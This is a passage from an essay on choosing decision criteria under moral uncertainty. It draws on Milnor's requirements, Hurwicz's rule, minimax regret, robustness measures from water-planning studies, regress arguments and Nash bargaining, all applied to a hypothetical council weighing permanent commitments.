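*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains another surprising consequence of such requirements, which Leonid Hurwicz found in 1951. If a consistent ranking satisfies a form of dominance, symmetry and splitting, it can depend only on each option's best and worst scores. Suppose one option scores 95 in five cases and 5 in the sixth, while another scores 5 in five cases and 95 in the sixth. A council that accepts these requirements must be indifferent between the two options, even though the first is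 surely better. In Milnor's proof, adding the mixing requirement means the ranking can depend only on the worst score, which gives maximin.

### Which requirements matter for moral theories

Splitting is the hardest requirement for the council to give up. Maskin (1979) notes that people can describe the same world using many different lists of states. Lists of moral theories are even more arbitrary, since a philosopher can easily divide one account of wellbeing into three. If a criterion violates splitting, whoever writes the list can influence which commitments become permanent.

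How a criterion handles uniform shifts in scores is almost as important. If two theories have no common zero point, adding 40 to every score under one of them changes only the notation, as converting Celsius to kelvin does. A council whose choice changed as a result would be basing a permanent commitment on an arbitrary convention. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule can change their choices in this way, which counts heavily against them unless the council can justify comparing levels of goodness across theories.

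The case for menu independence is less clear. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, calls minimax regret "a non-starter for a theory of rational decision" because it lacks this property. That seems too strong, because a new option changes what people are giving up. Lacking it is a bigger problem when the choice is permanent, because nobody can vote again after a new option is discovered. A council could limit manipulation by closing the list of options before anyone scores them.

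Minimax regret therefore meets the two requirements that matter most here, but it needs the theories to share a common unit. Milnor's requirements don't prevent the choice from changing when only one theory's unit changes, and such a change was enough to make the council choose Welfare order.

Symmetry also requires a way to compare scores across cases. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) considers a firm whose possible payoffs are 0 or 1 in a recession and 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. No payoff can occur in both cases, so symmetry doesn't determine how to trade one against the other. The firm could ignore the recession and still satisfy every requirement that Milnor used to derive maximin. Puppe and Schlag derive maximin and minimax regret when the ranges of payoffs overlap and some added conditions hold. If moral theories have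 no shared scale, nobody can say whether their ranges overlap, so the council can't use these results to justify either rule.

Cordone notes that the impossibility holds only "without additional information". Credences are one kind, and a council that has them can give up symmetry, since a theory with a credence of 0.6 isn't interchangeable with one at 0.3. Maximising expected value then meets the other requirements, because splitting a theory also splits its credence. This method still needs a common unit and credences that the council can trust. A council that uses maximality gives up ordering instead, and some options remain incomparable.

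Robust satisficing violates more of the requirements than any of the classic rules does. With a fixed threshold, it is independent of the menu, but it violates dominance, continuity, even shifts, splitting and mixing. Its advantage for the council is that it needs no common unit.

### How much the measure matters in water planning

In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) compared ways of generating options, sampling possible futures, measuring robustness and finding the most important uncertainties when planning water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. Different choices among these methods led to substantially different plans.

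The utilities could restrict water use, transfer water between themselves, save money for droughts and buy insurance. *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) reports that the utilities wanted reliability above 99 per cent, restrictions less than 20 per cent of the time and a worst-case cost below 5 per cent. Of the robustness measures compared, only one, a form of robust satisficing that applied several standards at once, led to a plan that met all three. This is useful evidence that a measure should reflect what people need, but the test favoured a measure designed around such requirements.

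Reed and Herman also found that growth in demand affected success more than hydrology did. Planners who looked only at climate could have missed the main cause of failure, whichever measure they used.

Giuliani and Castelletti (2016) found in *Is robustness really robust?* that a system's performance under climate change varied considerably with the measure of robustness. Misjudging the decision maker's attitude made simulations of future decisions less accurate and generally led to underestimates of performance. They recommend treating the definition of robustness as one of the uncertain parameters. This recommendation also applies to No commitment and Short list, because their results depend on decisions by later councils, which may use a different criterion.

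McPhail and colleagues examined why the measures disagree, using three cases: new water supplies for Adelaide, a regulated lake in Italy, and flood protection on a hypothetical river resembling part of the Rhine. Measures differ in whether they use scores or regrets, how much weight they give to bad futures, and whether they reward good performance or low variability. Measures are more likely to rank plans the same way if they are alike in these ways, or if one plan beats another across most futures.

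Neither condition holds very well in the example. The four options make six pairs. Equal weighting and minimax regret rank five of them the same way, maximin and minimax regret four, and equal weighting and maximin only three. But all of these rules, and Hurwicz's rule with equal weights, rank Short list above both Welfare order and No commitment. They disagree mainly about whether Short list ranks above Division.

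An adaptive plan still requires choosing a definition of robustness. *How robust is a robust policy?* points out that when and how to adapt a policy depends on that definition, and that planners have had little guidance on which one to use.

### Doubt about the criterion itself

If the council is unsure which criterion is right, it seems to need another criterion to choose among them. It could be unsure about that one too, and so on without end. Andrew Sepielli discussed this regress in 2013.

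Some philosophers would end the regress by holding that at least one standard of rational choice applies to everyone, whatever they believe about it. This resembles Weatherson's view that the true moral principles apply even to people who doubt them. If these philosophers are right, the council doesn't need infinitely many criteria, but it still has to work out which standard is correct. Milnor's theorem makes this harder, because reasonable requirements can support several incompatible rules. Defenders of the view also have to explain why the council should allow for doubts about morality but not for doubts about rationality.

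Another response accepts every level of doubt and looks for a fixed point, where further levels no longer change the answer. Suppose the council is torn between equal weighting, which gives Short list 62.5, and maximin, which gives it 40. It is also unsure whether to average these numbers, which gives 51.3, or to be more cautious and go only a quarter of the way from the lower to the higher, which gives 45.6. Combining those two results in the same two ways gives 48.4 and 47.0. The gap shrinks by three quarters each time, and the numbers converge on 47.5. Division scores 50 under both equal weighting and maximin, so the council picks it.

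Mathematical results show that such convergence can happen under fairly general conditions, provided the scores at each level measure how much better one option is than another. But the answer depends on which methods of combining scores the council considers. If it replaced the cautious method with an optimistic one that goes three quarters of the way up, the numbers would converge on 55 and Short list would win. The fixed point ends the regress, but whoever draws up the list of methods still influences the result. This approach also treats the outputs of rival criteria as amounts on a common scale, which is at least as doubtful as doing so for moral theories.

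The council could instead make a permanent commitment only where all the criteria agree, but a simple version of this policy works badly in the example. Maximin favours Division and the other three criteria favour Short list, so the council would end up with No commitment, even though all four criteria rank Short list above it.

A better version compares options in pairs and discards any option that ranks below another under every criterion. This leaves Division and Short list, so the council still needs a way to choose between them. The method works better for single prohibitions. With the invented scores, the bar on permanent rule ranks above No commitment under all four criteria. However, an optimist could break this agreement by adding a criterion that counts only each option's best score, which the bar lowers from 95 to 94. The council therefore can't rely on agreement alone. It would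 also need a reason to exclude that criterion, such as the danger of ignoring every bad outcome.

### Bargaining between theories

Like Kaczmarek and colleagues, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt treat moral uncertainty as a bargain between representatives of the theories, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In the weighted version of a formula by the mathematician John Nash, the representatives choose the option a that maximises

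(v₁(a) − d₁)^c₁ × (v₂(a) − d₂)^c₂ × … × (vₙ(a) − dₙ)^cₙ

where vᵢ(a) is the option's score under theory i, dᵢ is the score under that theory if negotiations fail, and cᵢ is the chooser's credence in the theory. They consider only options that leave no representative worse off than having no deal.

Bargaining between representatives of the theories has large advantages over the robust rules. Doubling every score under one theory doubles its representative's gain from every option, so the ranking of options stays the same. A theory therefore can't take over the decision just because its stakes are enormous. Adding a constant to every score under a theory doesn't change the ranking either, because the constant cancels out. Splitting a theory into two identical versions and dividing its credence between them also makes no difference.

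The result depends instead on what happens if negotiations fail. Suppose the credences are equal, p is 0.5, and the council makes no commitment if there is no deal. Without a deal, the total welfare representative gets 55, the suffering-first representative 45 and the self-government representative 55. Short list gives them 65, 60 and 62.5, while every other permanent option leaves at least one of them worse off than having no deal. They therefore agree on Short list, as they would for any p between about 0.17 and 0.71. Division wins below that range and No commitment wins above it.

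Now suppose that, if there is no deal, a lottery picks one representative to decide alone. The total welfare representative would choose Welfare order, and the other two would choose Short list. The lottery's expected value under total welfare is 73.3, so the total welfare representative refuses Short list, which is worth only 65. No other deal would satisfy everyone, so the lottery goes ahead, with a one-third chance of fixing the welfare-maximising order everywhere. Only the assumption about what happens without a deal has changed, and because the negotiators are imaginary, nothing determines which assumption is right.

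Another problem with the right to refuse is that it lets a theory with very little credence block a commitment. A believer in one rightful ruler would prefer No commitment to a bar on permanent rule, so if the council has any credence in that theory, the theory's representative can veto the bar. Credence affects how the gains are shared but not the right to a veto.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness is better overall, although bargaining seems less prone to fanaticism. For a permanent commitment, the veto is probably the more serious problem. Ignoring theories with very low credence would require an arbitrary cut-off, as it does under minimax regret.

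### Acceptable to the people it binds

Some of Milnor's requirements change meaning when the cases represent groups of people instead of possible truths. Symmetry becomes a principle of political equality. Splitting changes even more, because two people with identical views should each count, while two identical versions of a theory should count only once.

A criterion that is reasonable for one chooser can also be unacceptable to people with opposing views. If a council maximises expected value using its own credences, a camp that loses has no reason to accept those credences or the exchange rate between theories, even if the council believes it has taken every theory into account. Robust satisficing is easier for opposing camps to accept if each can set its own standard of "good enough", and so is bargaining, because each camp judges an offer by its own values. These advantages matter less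 to a council whose only aim is to find the right answer.

The camps would also argue about which criterion to use, because they can work out which option each criterion would select. Adherents of suffering-first who expect bad deliberation would favour maximin, since it leads to Division. Optimistic supporters of self-government would ask for a high threshold, since it leads to No commitment. Choosing the criterion before anyone draws up the options would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the camps could still guess which kinds of rule would help them.

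In real negotiations, at least, something definite happens if talks fail, but that outcome may reflect power more than justice. Suppose the total welfare camp would then have an even chance of imposing Welfare order by force, with No commitment as the result otherwise. With p at 0.5, refusing a deal is worth 72.5 to that camp, so it rejects Short list. Under Nash's formula, the threat counts in the camp's favour even though it gives nobody else a reason to think the result legitimate. A fair process would have to exclude gains from such threats.

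Most of the people whom a permanent commitment would bind can't take part in negotiating it and can't threaten anyone. Trustees could negotiate for them, but today's camps would choose the trustees and might pick people who share their views. The best protection may be to limit what anyone can make permanent. A council that permanently fixes only a ban on torture requires later people to accept much less than one that fixes how they must use every galaxy. Later people could also review the criterion for any decision left open, even the criterion that was used to justify leaving it open.
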